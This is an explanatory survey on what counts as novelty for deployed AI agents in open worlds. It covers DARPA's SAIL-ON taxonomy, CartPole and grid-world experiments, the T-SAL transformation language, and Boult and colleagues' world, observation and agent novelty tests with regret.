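# Novelty in open worlds: what counts as a change that a deployed agent must detect

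## What is novelty in an open world?

In artificial intelligence research, a novelty is an unexpected, lasting change in the characteristics of an agent's environment while the agent is operating. An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a game-playing program or a delivery robot. Its environment is everything it acts in, including objects, other agents and the rules by which things change. Designers build or train agents on assumptions about that environment, and novelty researchers study what happens when one of those assumptions stops being true during operation.

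*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An agent moves about a grid that contains a yellow key, a blue key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. The agent learns to fetch the yellow key, unlock the door with it and go to the goal. Then the yellow key stops working, and only the blue key opens the door.

Some standard terms help us say exactly what changed. The state of the environment is its full arrangement at one moment, including where the agent stands, where each key lies and whether the door is locked. An action is a move available to the agent, such as stepping forward or picking up an object. The transition function is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that gives the next state from the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes, and its internal model is its explicit or learned representation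 of how the environment behaves. A planning agent might store the line "the yellow key opens the door" in a file that its designer can read. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, point out that when an agent learns by trial and error, its assumptions are instead implicit in the simulations that shaped its policy.

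In these terms, the change of keys is tiny. The grid looks the same and the agent has the same actions. The transition function differs only in the few states where the agent stands at the door with a key, but the old policy always leads to one of those states.

Balloch and colleagues measured the effect on a six-by-six grid. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward). After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 attempts at the task, they changed which key opened the door. Performance dropped steeply. The agent could adapt only by continuing to learn as before. It needed about 300,000 more steps to settle, more than half as many as in the original training, and it then earned a lower reward than before the change.

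### Closed and open worlds

In a closed world, someone has fixed the possibilities in advance. Such a world can still be unpredictable. Dice make Monopoly uncertain, but the rules fix what the dice can do. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes how engineers design for a closed world. They write a closed description of the task, such as a fixed set of diseases and symptoms, and then optimise a system to solve it. For a safety-critical system, they also list the known hazards and put a margin of safety around each one.

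An open world can change in ways that neither the agent nor its designer foresaw. In *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), an announcement from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, programme manager Ted Senator imagined someone changing the rules of chess in the middle of a game. The board might become larger, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all of the opponent's pawns. A chess program can handle an unfamiliar position, but Senator asked how it would know that it was no longer playing the same game.

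Dietterich and his colleagues trained an image classifier to identify freshwater insects, whose mix in a stream indicates which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy in this closed world, where every insect belonged to a known class. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a field sample may also contain leaves and trash. The team estimated an error rate of around 20% in telling unfamiliar classes from the 54 familiar ones, and Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone deals with that problem.

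Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that listing everything that could change cannot, in general, close an open world, because any set of worlds and transformations that one can enumerate is by definition another closed world. For example, a designer could improve the grid agent by training it with the working key chosen at random in each attempt. The agent could then handle a larger world, but that world would still be closed, and a door that needs both keys at once would lie outside it.

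So whether an event is a novelty depends on the agent. The change of keys is a novelty for the agent that had only used the yellow key, but not for the one that trained on both. Mohan and colleagues adopt this view explicitly. They count a shift as a novelty when the agent is unprepared for it, meaning that its internal model does not cover the shift and the agent has not met anything similar in training or experience.

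### The working definition

Mohan and colleagues define novelty as an unexpected and unknown shift that permanently alters the environment's composition, its dynamics or its interactions with the agent. The definition at the start of this section is similar but uses "lasting" instead of "permanently", because a temporary change can still last long enough for an agent to benefit from revising its model. For example, if a strong current runs along a coast for two months, an underwater vehicle working there should revise its model of the water, even though the current will eventually stop. A door that jams once doesn't justify such a revision. Distinguishing lasting changes from one-off events is part of the larger problem of separating novelty from ordinary uncertainty.

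The words "while the agent is operating" also exclude improvements that developers make by retraining the agent between versions. When developers of self-driving cars collect data on unusual events from a whole fleet, retrain the software and ship a new version, the cars improve through the developers' work and on the developers' schedule. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, distinguish this from their own subject, in which the agent must recognise and adapt to the change by itself and in real time. Continual or lifelong learning is closer to that subject, but its learner works through a series of tasks, usually with known boundaries between them, and researchers test it on the earlier tasks as well as the current one. The grid agent gets no notice that a new task has begun, and it isn't tested on whether it remembers how the yellow key used to work.

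Researchers do not agree on what "novelty" and "open world" mean. Balloch and colleagues define novelty as a sudden change to the mechanics or properties of the environment, without mentioning what the agent expected. Holder and colleagues note that other authors use "open world" for narrower problems, such as recognising images from classes that were absent in training. An older use comes from logic, where a system makes the closed-world assumption if it treats as false whatever it does not know to be true.

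### Langley's problem statement

A definition of novelty does not yet say what an agent should do about one. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, supplied this by stating the task as a set of inputs and an output:

- Given: an agent architecture that uses expertise to operate in a range of environments.
- Given: expertise that lets the agent perform acceptably in that range.
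- Given: limited experience with an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes make performance worse.
- Find: when the changes occurred, and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again.

Langley describes an unmanned underwater vehicle, designed to work near the surface off a coast, that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, and its sonar returns distorted reflections. Near a volcanic vent, it meets upward currents that its model does not include and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. The vehicle must adapt quickly enough to avoid disaster and continue its mission.

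The statement applies whether people wrote the original expertise by hand or a machine learned it. The agent must revise that expertise faster than the environment changes, which means working from few observations. Langley therefore doubts that reinforcement learning alone is enough, since it can need millions of repeated runs, which a physical vehicle does not get. The grid agent supports this doubt on a small scale, because 300,000 steps is not limited experience. Langley also thinks that relearning everything from scratch would be wasteful, because usually only some aspects of the environment have changed. For example, most of what the vehicle's designers knew about water is still true beside the vent.

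Langley's problem covers only changes that degrade performance. If the door in the grid were now unlocked, the old policy would still work, though the agent would make an unnecessary trip to fetch a key. Under Langley's formulation the agent would have no change to detect, but other definitions do count such a change.

### Detection, characterisation and accommodation

Researchers divide the response to novelty into three abilities. Detection is recognising that the environment has changed, as when the grid agent recognises that the door's failure to open wasn't a chance event. Characterisation is working out what has changed, in this case that the door now needs the blue key instead of the yellow one. Accommodation is revising the internal model or the behaviour so that the agent performs well again, here by going to the blue key.

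In Langley's proposed architecture, a performance element does the agent's job, a monitoring element compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element generates and weighs hypotheses about the cause of a mismatch, and a repair element corrects the faulty piece of expertise. If a vehicle keeps veering to the right, for example, the diagnostic element has to determine whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller, because the repair depends on the cause.

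An agent can have some of these three abilities without the others. The agent that Balloch and colleagues trained eventually accommodated the new key, in a loose sense, but it had no mechanism for detecting or characterising changes. Its policy drifted until it was earning reward again. An agent could also detect a change and then simply stop and call for a person. In some settings that would be the better design, since an agent that keeps acting on an outdated model can do damage long before it has relearned the task.

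### Where the idea came from

Several older fields study something like novelty. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) single out anomaly detection, which looks for data points that do not fit the rest, and concept drift, which concerns data whose statistical pattern shifts over time. They observe that most of this work deals with changes in distributions, or how often various values occur. They found far less work on structural changes, such as a new rule in a game, where an agent has only a few discrete observations to go on.

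Computer vision researchers approached novelty through classification. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) noted that almost all tests of recognition algorithms had been "closed set", with every class in the test already known from training. They considered open-set tests, which also include images from unknown classes, more realistic. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) wrote in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that a classifier in this setting must accurately classify the classes it has seen and deal effectively with those it has not. In *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey published six years after the first paper, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) still judged the techniques of the time "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", especially for deep neural networks.

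In the same year DARPA started the SAIL-ON programme on the wider problem. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), reviewed the shortcomings of earlier approaches. Expert systems were brittle and expensive to keep up to date. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, required careful engineering before deployment. Open-set classifiers could detect letters added to a collection of digits, but they did not apply to changes of environment, task or goal during operation. DARPA also objected that researchers often tested their solutions on novelties they had invented themselves.

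The SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, aimed to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterising novelty, to create systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and to evaluate those systems in several domains, one of them military. Holder and colleagues report that it selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the two groups separate so that the designers could not anticipate the changes. Much of the current vocabulary comes from this work. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), a study of game strategies, credits SAIL-ON with formally separating the abilities to detect, characterise and adapt to novelty.

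DARPA's SAIL-ON program needed a definition of novelty that would fit chess, image recognition and driving alike. DARPA defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". The word "implicit" is the most important part of this definition. For example, no one who trains a grid agent writes down that keys will keep their function. The assumption comes to light only when it fails, so a designer cannot easily list such assumptions beforehand.

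Kejriwal and Thomas call this general definition a good one but note that it covers a very large space of novelties. They illustrate the range with Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them. On the American board, the blue group consists of Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties. If only Boardwalk is changed to lime green, a colour that no other property has, its owner can build there without owning Park Place. If both are changed to lime green, the game plays exactly as before. Each change breaks an assumption about the board, but only the first gives a good player a reason to do anything differently.

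DARPA's wording also covers an assumption that fails once and holds from then on, whereas the other definition requires a lasting shift. The two definitions therefore overlap but are not the same. Interest in novelty has continued since the programme ended; for example, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) applies the concept to terminal agents, which are language-model systems that work by giving commands to a computer.

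### CartPole

Much of the research on novelty uses a simple control problem called CartPole. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used software version, traces the problem to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole is attached by a free-swinging joint to a cart on a frictionless track. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns one point. The episode (a single attempt) ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the step limit is reached. The limit is 500 steps in the current version and was 200 in the earlier one.

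The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. How these numbers change depends on quantities the agent never observes. Boult and colleagues list these hidden quantities with their default values, including gravity (9.8), the force of a push (10.0), the cart's mass (1.0), the pole's length (1.0) and the time between updates (0.02 seconds).

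CartPole is useful for this reason. Suppose an experimenter halves the force of a push. With the default settings, one push on a stationary cart with the pole upright adds about 0.2 to the cart's velocity; with half the force, it adds about 0.1. Both velocities are ordinary, so the next observation alone doesn't reveal the change. An agent can notice it only if it has some expectation of what a push should do.

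Mohan and colleagues use a three-dimensional variant, CartPole++, in which the agent can push the cart in four directions and must keep the pole up for 200 steps. One version also has spheres flying through the space.

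## What can change in an environment?

A researcher who wants to state exactly what a novelty changes first needs a description of the whole environment, including the parts that normally stay fixed. Mohan and colleagues, whose planning architecture is called HYDRA, describe an environment E with six components:

E = (S, A, H, F, G, O)

- S is the set of states that the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions that the agent can take.
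- H is the set of happenings, which occur without the agent choosing them, such as a ball falling or bouncing off a wall.
- F is the transition function, which here covers happenings as well as actions.
- G is the set of goal states, the part of S that the agent is trying to reach.
- O is the observation function, which determines what the agent perceives in each state.

For an agent that learns from rewards, a reward function can replace G.

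A novelty is then a function ν (the Greek letter nu) that takes the environment, alters one or more of the six components, and returns a new environment E′:

ν(E) → E′

Even a small shift in one of the probabilities in F satisfies this formula. But a novelty must also be a change that the agent is unprepared for, so the formula identifies only candidates.

In the same notation, the agent's internal model, D, approximates E but not E′. The agent has to describe the difference between E and E′ using the elements of D, which limits how it can characterise the change. An agent whose model has no term for wind might conclude only that its pushes to the left have become weaker.

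### One change in CartPole

Boult and colleagues include a horizontal force on the cart among CartPole's hidden quantities, with a default value of zero. Suppose a steady wind starts to push the cart to the right with a force of 4, compared with 10 for each of the agent's pushes. The total force is then 14 to the right when the agent pushes right, and 6 to the left when it pushes left. If the cart is at rest with the pole upright, a push to the right adds about 0.27 to its speed and a push to the left adds about 0.12, compared with about 0.2 for either push without the wind.

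We can go through the six components in turn:

- H gains a new happening, the wind pressing on the cart.
- F changes, because the same state and the same push now lead to a different next state.
- S may or may not change. If the wind is constant, its strength can be a fixed number inside F. If the strength varies from moment to moment, the next state depends on it, so S needs an extra variable.
- A stays the same, since the agent can still push left or right.
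- G stays the same, since the same positions and angles count as success, although the agent now needs different pushes to stay within them.
- O stays the same, unless the wind also bends the angle sensor so that it reads two degrees too high.

So the wind changes at least two components and possibly four. Mohan and colleagues note that a single novelty often changes several. Other changes to CartPole would affect the components that the wind does not. For example, narrowing the permitted tilt from 12 degrees to 6 would change G, and disabling the push to the right would change A.

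Test environments usually allow only some of these changes. Mohan and colleagues list eight types of novelty, and the CartPole++ environment could produce four of them. Their examples are a heavier cart, a change in how much energy objects bounce with, a pole that is attracted to blocks, and a change in gravity. They also used a version of Angry Birds and a crafting task based on Minecraft. None of the three environments could give the agent a new type of action or a new goal, so experiments in them cannot show how an agent would handle those changes.

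### Langley's four families

The six components divide an environment by the role each part plays in a decision. Langley instead starts from what a physical world contains (space and time, structures, processes and constraints) and describes a family of transformations for each.

Spatio-temporal transformations change the setting. They can enlarge or shrink the space, or turn a flat world into a sphere. They can also change fields, which are quantities with a value at every place and time, such as the salinity of seawater. For the underwater vehicle, a current might reverse, or a previously constant viscosity might start to vary from place to place.

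Structural transformations change the things in the world and the categories they belong to. A new species might appear, or known objects might acquire a new attribute, such as texture. Langley also counts changes to the contents of agents' memories as structural, such as a change in whom another agent regards as an ally.

Process transformations change how things behave over time. Physical processes include falling and chemical reactions. Control processes determine what an agent's actions do to objects, and perceptual processes determine how objects produce perceptions. Langley's examples of changes include adding hailstorms, allowing jumps and creating blind spots.

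Constraint transformations change what can happen and under what conditions. For example, a chemical reaction might start to occur at a lower temperature. They also include changes to agents' goals, such as the priority of collecting samples, and to a group's norms, such as the rules of a race.

A change in one family can have effects that look like a change in another. If the water becomes more viscous, the vehicle moves more slowly, but the equations for its propeller stay the same because they take viscosity as an input. The agent should update its value for viscosity. If it rewrote the equations instead, it would probably go wrong again when it reached thinner water.

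Langley wanted a theory of this kind partly because it would suggest testable hypotheses. One is that agents will recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes, which are structural, than from changes to interactions and capabilities, which involve processes. Testing this requires a reliable way to tell which family a change belongs to.

### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

The teams in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme also needed a common list of novelty types, and began with nine: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Langley matched each to part of the four-family scheme, treating capabilities, for instance, as control processes.

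Kejriwal and Thomas used three early categories of novelty in their work on Monopoly. Recolouring a property was an attribute novelty, adding a new kind of building alongside houses and hotels was a class novelty, and scrambling the order of the board was a representation novelty. They classed a biased die as a class novelty but admitted that it was unclear whether the die belonged to an unseen class of objects, since the game already has dice. They did not think the distinction mattered in practice.

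The programme revised its list several times. Holder and colleagues give the final version, which has eight types in three categories, and illustrate each type with a change to chess.

| Category | Type | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things that do not pursue goals | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Other entities that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
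| Single entities | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's pieces |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that do not depend on any particular entity | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
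| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

Each type in this list includes the older categories of new classes, new attributes and new representations. For example, a new kind of chess piece and a new property of an existing piece would both be object novelties.

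The programme meant the eight types to be mutually exclusive, but some changes seem to fit more than one. In Senator's example, rooks start to move like bishops, which could be a new attribute of an object, the rook, or a new action for the opponent. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, report that the wording was ambiguous enough for groups to apply different standards when they generated novelties. They add that "hierarchy" is only a historical name and that the types need not be ranked.

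### R-transformations and T-transformations

Molineaux and colleagues designed a formal language called T-SAL to replace the verbal definitions with formal ones. It is closely related to the languages that researchers use to describe problems to planning programs. A T-SAL environment consists of a domain and a scenario generator. The domain contains the dynamics, including the types of object, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the events and continuous processes that no agent controls. The scenario generator contains the distributions from which starting states are drawn and the formula that scores an agent's performance.

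An R-transformation changes the domain, and a T-transformation changes the scenario generator. The letters come from Wiggins's 2006 formal theory of creativity, in which R stands for the rules that constrain a universe and T for the rules for moving through it.

One of their examples is Mudworld, where rovers cross a six-by-six grid to reach their destinations. Each square has a 30% chance of being muddy, and mud slows a rover to about half speed. If an experimenter raises the chance of mud to 60%, that is a T-transformation, because the new scenarios follow the old rules. If the experimenter adds a rule that driving through mud drains the battery, that is an R-transformation.

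The language has 30 R-transformations, and most of them add or remove a single element, such as a type of object, an action, a precondition or the trigger of an event. The T-transformations replace default values, distributions or the scoring formula. An experimenter builds a novelty by applying a sequence of these edits. For example, Molineaux and colleagues limit how much a CartPole agent can push by making four edits:

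1. Add a new quantity, the push budget.
2. Allow a push only if the budget exceeds its force.
3. Make each push subtract its force from the budget.
4. Start each agent's budget at 100.

The first three edits are R-transformations and the last is a T-transformation, so a single novelty can include both.

Molineaux and colleagues then give a formal test for each of the eight SAIL-ON types. To count as an object novelty, for instance, a sequence of edits must add a type of object, add a property of objects or change the distribution of such a property. The type or property must also be relevant, meaning roughly that it appears in some rule or in the scoring formula. A new colour for the pole in ordinary CartPole would fail this test because nothing depends on colour, whereas colour is relevant in Monopoly because the rule about building houses depends on it.

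### Why the same event can fall into either class

The formal tests are exact, but they apply to a written description of an environment, and people can describe the same environment in more than one way. In CartPole, for example, a designer might store each agent's force as a number in the starting state, with a default value of 1, and write the rule that a push adds this number to the cart's velocity. An experimenter who then halves the force by changing the default value to 0.5 has made a T-transformation.

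Another designer might write the number directly into the action, so that a push adds 1 to the velocity. To halve the force, the experimenter then has to remove that effect and add one that increases the velocity by 0.5, which is an R-transformation. The cart moves the same way in both cases, so an agent could not tell from any observation which kind of transformation had occurred.

The SAIL-ON type of a change can also depend on how the environment is described. Suppose a rival agent controls a second cart and its pushes become weaker. If the scenario generator supplies the rival's force as a number, a new distribution for that number is an agent novelty. If the force is written into the effect of a push action that only the rival can perform, the weakening is an action novelty. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that design choices have sometimes moved a change from one type to another.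 They think the problem is worse for agents that have learned their own description of the environment, because that description may differ from the human one even when both fit the same observations.

The six components of HYDRA have the same weakness, because the component that a change falls under depends on what the state includes. Boult and colleagues include gravity and the force of a push in the state, along with the four numbers that the agent observes. Halving the force then changes a value in the state but not the transition function. If the state includes only the four observed numbers, halving the force changes the transition function.

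I think this ambiguity matters more for researchers comparing results than for an agent in the middle of a task. Holder and colleagues report that the ability to characterise novelties did not significantly help the SAIL-ON agents to adapt. But if one team finds that its agent copes well with structural changes and another finds the opposite, this may be because they described their environments differently. Researchers can test Langley's hypothesis about structures and processes only once they agree on a description.

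Unlike the other schemes, T-SAL also has no way to specify what an agent can observe, so it cannot express a robot losing its GPS signal. In HYDRA's notation, this loss is a change to O, and Langley would class it as a change to a perceptual process.

### Changes that make the task harder or easier

Balloch and colleagues, who built the grid with the two keys, classify novelties along three dimensions. The first is whether the change affects objects or actions. The second is whether it concerns a property of one thing, such as whether a door is locked, or a relation between things, such as which key opens which door. The third is how it affects the best solution to the task. A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, a shortcut novelty makes it shorter, and a delta novelty leaves it about as long as before. They supply 11 ready-made novelties that cover every combination, including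 these six:

| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Actions | The agent must give the pick-up command twice | The agent can handle only blue objects instead of only yellow ones | Each forward command moves the agent two squares |

Balloch and colleagues use "action" for how the agent's own actions work, whereas action novelties in the SAIL-ON hierarchy concern the behaviour of other agents. Readers therefore need to check which meaning applies when they see a claim that an agent handles action novelties well.

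Balloch and colleagues count everything except an agent's decision-making as part of its environment, including the agent's body, its sensors and the effects of its actions. On this view, a jammed wheel is a change in a robot's environment.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) restates the scheme using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. A novelty transforms a source process into a target process. In this version, the third dimension also concerns how complex the best solution is for a given agent, so the same change might be a barrier for one agent but not another.

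Balloch also separates the domain (the states, actions and transition function) from the task (the reward and the set of best policies). The change of keys alters the domain. It also alters the task, even though the goal and the reward stay the same, because the best policy now fetches the blue key.

The third dimension has an advantage over the other schemes because rewriting an environment's rules in an equivalent form does not change the length of the best solution, so a barrier still counts as one under any accurate description. But to use this dimension, a researcher has to know the best solution both before and after the change, which is easy on a six-by-six grid but not for chess on a wider board.

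Balloch and colleagues assume that the agent's mission, the number of its actions, and the size and shape of its observations stay fixed. The agent can still gain new abilities, because an action that used to do nothing can begin to have an effect. Their scheme doesn't cover changes in other agents' behaviour, such as an adversary that starts to cooperate, and it doesn't distinguish a change to one door from a change to every door. They name both as gaps for later work.

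### Can a list of changes ever be complete?

All these schemes build novel environments from a set of elements and operations, so they are open to Boult and colleagues' objection that whatever someone can enumerate is just another closed world.

Boult and colleagues' theory defines novelty by a test of whether a situation differs enough from what the agent has already experienced. It does not include a method for producing novelties. They compare this to the way an equation defines a shape. For example, anyone can use the equation x² + y² = 1 to check whether a point lies on a certain circle without having a procedure for drawing the circle. They accept that a theory that generates novelties can be consistent with their definition, but they do not require one.

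Molineaux and colleagues want a generative language because, in the benchmarks they reviewed, experts had constructed the novelties by hand and each set applied to only one environment. T-SAL has a short list of edits, but an experimenter can choose the objects, numbers and rules in each edit and chain edits into sequences of any length. The language can therefore describe infinitely many novelties, and a program could generate them at random.

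A language can describe infinitely many changes and still leave some out, just as the even numbers are infinite but exclude every odd number. T-SAL, for example, leaves out all changes to what an agent can observe. So I think Boult and colleagues are right that no such language can capture everything that might happen in an open world.

A fair test needs changes that the agent's designers have not prepared for and that other researchers can reproduce, but it does not need a complete list of possible changes. Two laboratories can reproduce a written sequence of edits by applying it to the same environment, which lets them compare very different agents. Molineaux and colleagues argue that definitions based on an agent's own experience make such comparisons difficult, because two agents would face the same novelty only if they had identical histories. However, their 2023 paper does not fully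 define T-SAL's semantics, so other laboratories would have to settle some details before running such a test.

The first need depends on secrecy as well as on the language. Kejriwal and Thomas's Monopoly simulator can produce hundreds of novelties, alone or in combination, and SAIL-ON separated designers from testers, which kept the particular changes hidden. But if the designers knew which language the testers were using, they could build an agent that searched through that language's edits whenever a prediction failed. Such an agent might do very well on every test the language could generate and still have no way to recognise a change outside it, such as a lost GPS signal.

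## Does a change count if the agent cannot see it or is not harmed by it?

Knowing exactly what has changed in an environment does not tell us whether the agent can notice the change, or whether it loses anything by carrying on as before. If a heater in a warehouse starts to leak carbon monoxide, a robot with only a camera sees the same shelves and stacks them just as well. Boult and colleagues designed their theory of novelty to handle such cases. They describe a task at three levels (the world itself, what the agent observes of it, and how the agent represents it internally) and ask at each level whether something is new.

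### Three spaces and a record of experience

The world space contains every state that the task-relevant part of the world can be in. The observation space contains every input the agent can receive, and the agent space contains the agent's internal states. In CartPole, a world state includes gravity and the force of a push, while an observation is only four numbers. A planning agent's internal state includes the values it assumes for gravity and force.

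The perceptual operator, P, turns a world state w into an observation x:

x = P(w)

The operator covers the sensors and any processing before the input reaches the agent. It can change over time, for example when a camera ages or an engineer replaces it.

The agent then applies a recognition function, which maps the observation and the current internal state to a new internal state and an action. Some internal states may stand for "this is new", but a designer can also build an agent without them. The grid agent with the two keys had none, so it could not register that the yellow key had stopped working.

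Boult and colleagues also need a record of experience, which lists every world state the agent has encountered. This record is separate from the agent's memory. If a delivery robot drove along a street last year and has since deleted the images, the street is still in the record. Nobody has such a record outside a simulator, so in general only an oracle, an imaginary observer with complete knowledge of the world, could consult it.

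The last ingredient is a measure of dissimilarity, which gives a number, zero or higher, for how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. For a robot that sorts parcels by weight, a red parcel and a blue parcel of the same weight can have a dissimilarity of zero. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, generalise the three spaces into a single kind of space and make explicit that the designer can choose a measure that distinguishes every type of state or one that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. Boult and colleagues advise caution in choosing the measure, because a new state of the world can affect a task in ways that nobody predicted.

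### Three tests for novelty

A world state w′ is a world novelty if its smallest dissimilarity to anything in the record exceeds a threshold:

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, over every w in the record

Suppose the threshold δ_w is 5 and the agent has encountered three states, whose dissimilarities to w′ are 12, 9 and 6. Then w′ is a world novelty. If the agent had also encountered a state with a dissimilarity of 3, w′ would count as familiar.

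The test for an observation novelty has the same form, but its measure, D_o, compares states after they pass through the perceptual operator, and it has its own threshold, δ_o.

An observation is an agent novelty if the agent cannot match it to any of its internal states, or if the agent enters a state reserved for new inputs. An observation that the agent matches to the wrong state does not count, as when a classifier labels an unfamiliar insect as a familiar one.

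All three tests apply to a state at one moment, so a single odd event can pass them. In this respect the theory is broader than a definition that requires a lasting shift. It can also cover lasting shifts, because a world state may include hidden quantities such as gravity and the probabilities of events. For example, a change in the proportions of familiar insects can be a world novelty even if no new species has arrived.

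### Regret

A novelty may do no harm, so Boult and colleagues add a measure of cost. The regret of an action is the loss it causes beyond the loss from the best available action:

regret = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a\*)

Here ℓ(w, a) is the loss from taking action a in world state w, and a\* is the best action in that state. In CartPole, the loss at each step is 1 if the pole or the cart passes its limit and 0 otherwise.

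Regret also has a version for each level. Suppose a self-driving car keeps to its usual speed on a road that looks dry but has black ice, and crashes. Slowing down would have prevented the crash, so the world regret is high. But a perfect driver with the same camera images would have kept to the same speed, so the observation regret is zero. Agent regret concerns the agent's own view of how well it acted, and a poor agent can have more regret than the best agent with the same observations.

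Only an oracle can compute world regret. An agent can estimate regret from its observations, especially if someone later tells it the right answers, but the estimate can mislead. The best decision on limited information sometimes turns out badly, and the agent may then wrongly conclude that it chose badly. Regret can also be computed only after the action, so an agent that meets something new cannot use it to decide how to respond.

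### The subtypes of novelty

By combining the three tests with regret, Boult and colleagues define six subtypes. The everyday examples here are illustrations.

| Subtype | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New in the world, new in the observations, and registered as new by the agent | Workers dig a trench across a street, and a delivery robot sees it and reports something unfamiliar |
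| Imperceptible | New in the world but not in the observations | Carbon monoxide fills a warehouse where the robot has only a camera |
| Faux | Not new in the world, but new in the observations or to the agent | A smear on the lens makes a security system report something new in an unchanged car park |
| Ignored | New in the world or the observations, but not registered as new by the agent | A supermarket checkout identifies a new variety of pear as an apple |
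| Managed | New in the world, with almost no regret | A new carpet slows a robot vacuum cleaner slightly, but it still cleans the whole room |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ greatly | Black ice covers a road that looks dry |

One event can belong to several subtypes. If the pear costs the same as the apple, the checkout's mistake is both ignored and managed. Black ice is both imperceptible and a nuisance, at least until the car starts to slide. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the scheme to software that transcribes handwriting. Unfamiliar characters, writers and backgrounds are all world novelties in this setting, but some may not affect the transcription.

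Nuisance novelties complicate the testing of agents. The tester knows what changed in the world and marks the agent on whether it responded, but the agent may have received no evidence of the change. Boult and colleagues therefore recommend that testers avoid nuisance novelties or at least allow for them in the scoring.

A change in a quantity that the agent never observes can still be perceptible in this sense. The CartPole agent never observes gravity, but a change in gravity alters how the pole moves from one observation to the next. Boult and colleagues count this indirect evidence, so they class the change as an observation novelty. Their example of an imperceptible novelty in CartPole is a change to a second, unobserved cart that has no influence on the first. No detection method could find such a change from the agent's existing observations, so if the change matters to people, as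 carbon monoxide does, the designer has to add a sensor.

The word "faux" is more contentious. Boult and colleagues place the sensors in the perceptual operator, outside the world state, so a permanently smeared lens leaves the world unchanged. Under a definition that counts what an agent can observe as part of its environment, the smear is a real novelty, and a robot would be right to report it. Researchers who score such a report as a false alarm need to say which definition they use.

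### The CartPole experiment

Boult and colleagues tested their measures on CartPole with agents that could not adapt. Each agent stored fixed values for gravity, the force of a push and the other hidden quantities. At every step it simulated a push in each direction and chose the one that would bring the pole closer to upright and still. It gave nearly all the weight to the pole's angle and a little to its angular velocity, and ignored the cart's position. The researchers then ran agents in worlds where the true values differed from the stored ones.

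To measure dissimilarity, they put the old world and the new world into the same observed state, applied the same push, and squared the difference between the next observations. They averaged the result over the states the agent passed through in the new world and over 20 starting positions. Two worlds that differ only in the starting angle of the pole have a dissimilarity of zero, as they should, because they work the same way.

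With the default settings, a single push on a stationary cart with the pole upright changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. Halving the force halves both numbers, so the squared differences are about 0.01 and 0.02, which gives a dissimilarity of 0.03. A steady wind with a force of 4 gives only about 0.02, so it is the smaller change by this measure.

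The effects on performance did not follow that order. Moderate changes in gravity or in the force of a push had no effect on how well the agent balanced the pole, which surprised Boult and colleagues. A sideways force did reduce performance, and the reduction grew with the gap between the true force and the one the agent assumed.

This is probably because the agent uses its internal model only to choose between two pushes. If it overestimates the force of a push, it misjudges how far the pole will move but still predicts correctly which push will bring the pole back towards upright. A wrong value for gravity shifts the predictions for both pushes by the same amount, which rarely changes the choice. A sideways force affects the choice more directly. Boult and colleagues explain that an agent whose cart is being driven to the right should probably push left.

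The agent could not tolerate pushes that were too weak to overcome gravity or so strong that a single one tipped the pole past its permitted angle.

So the size of a prediction error is a poor guide to whether a change matters. An agent that responded only to the largest errors could spend its time on a weaker push and overlook the wind. But this result depends on the agent and the task. An agent that could choose exactly how hard to push would need to know the effect of each push, so the same change in force might make it fail.

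### Regret and falling performance are different things

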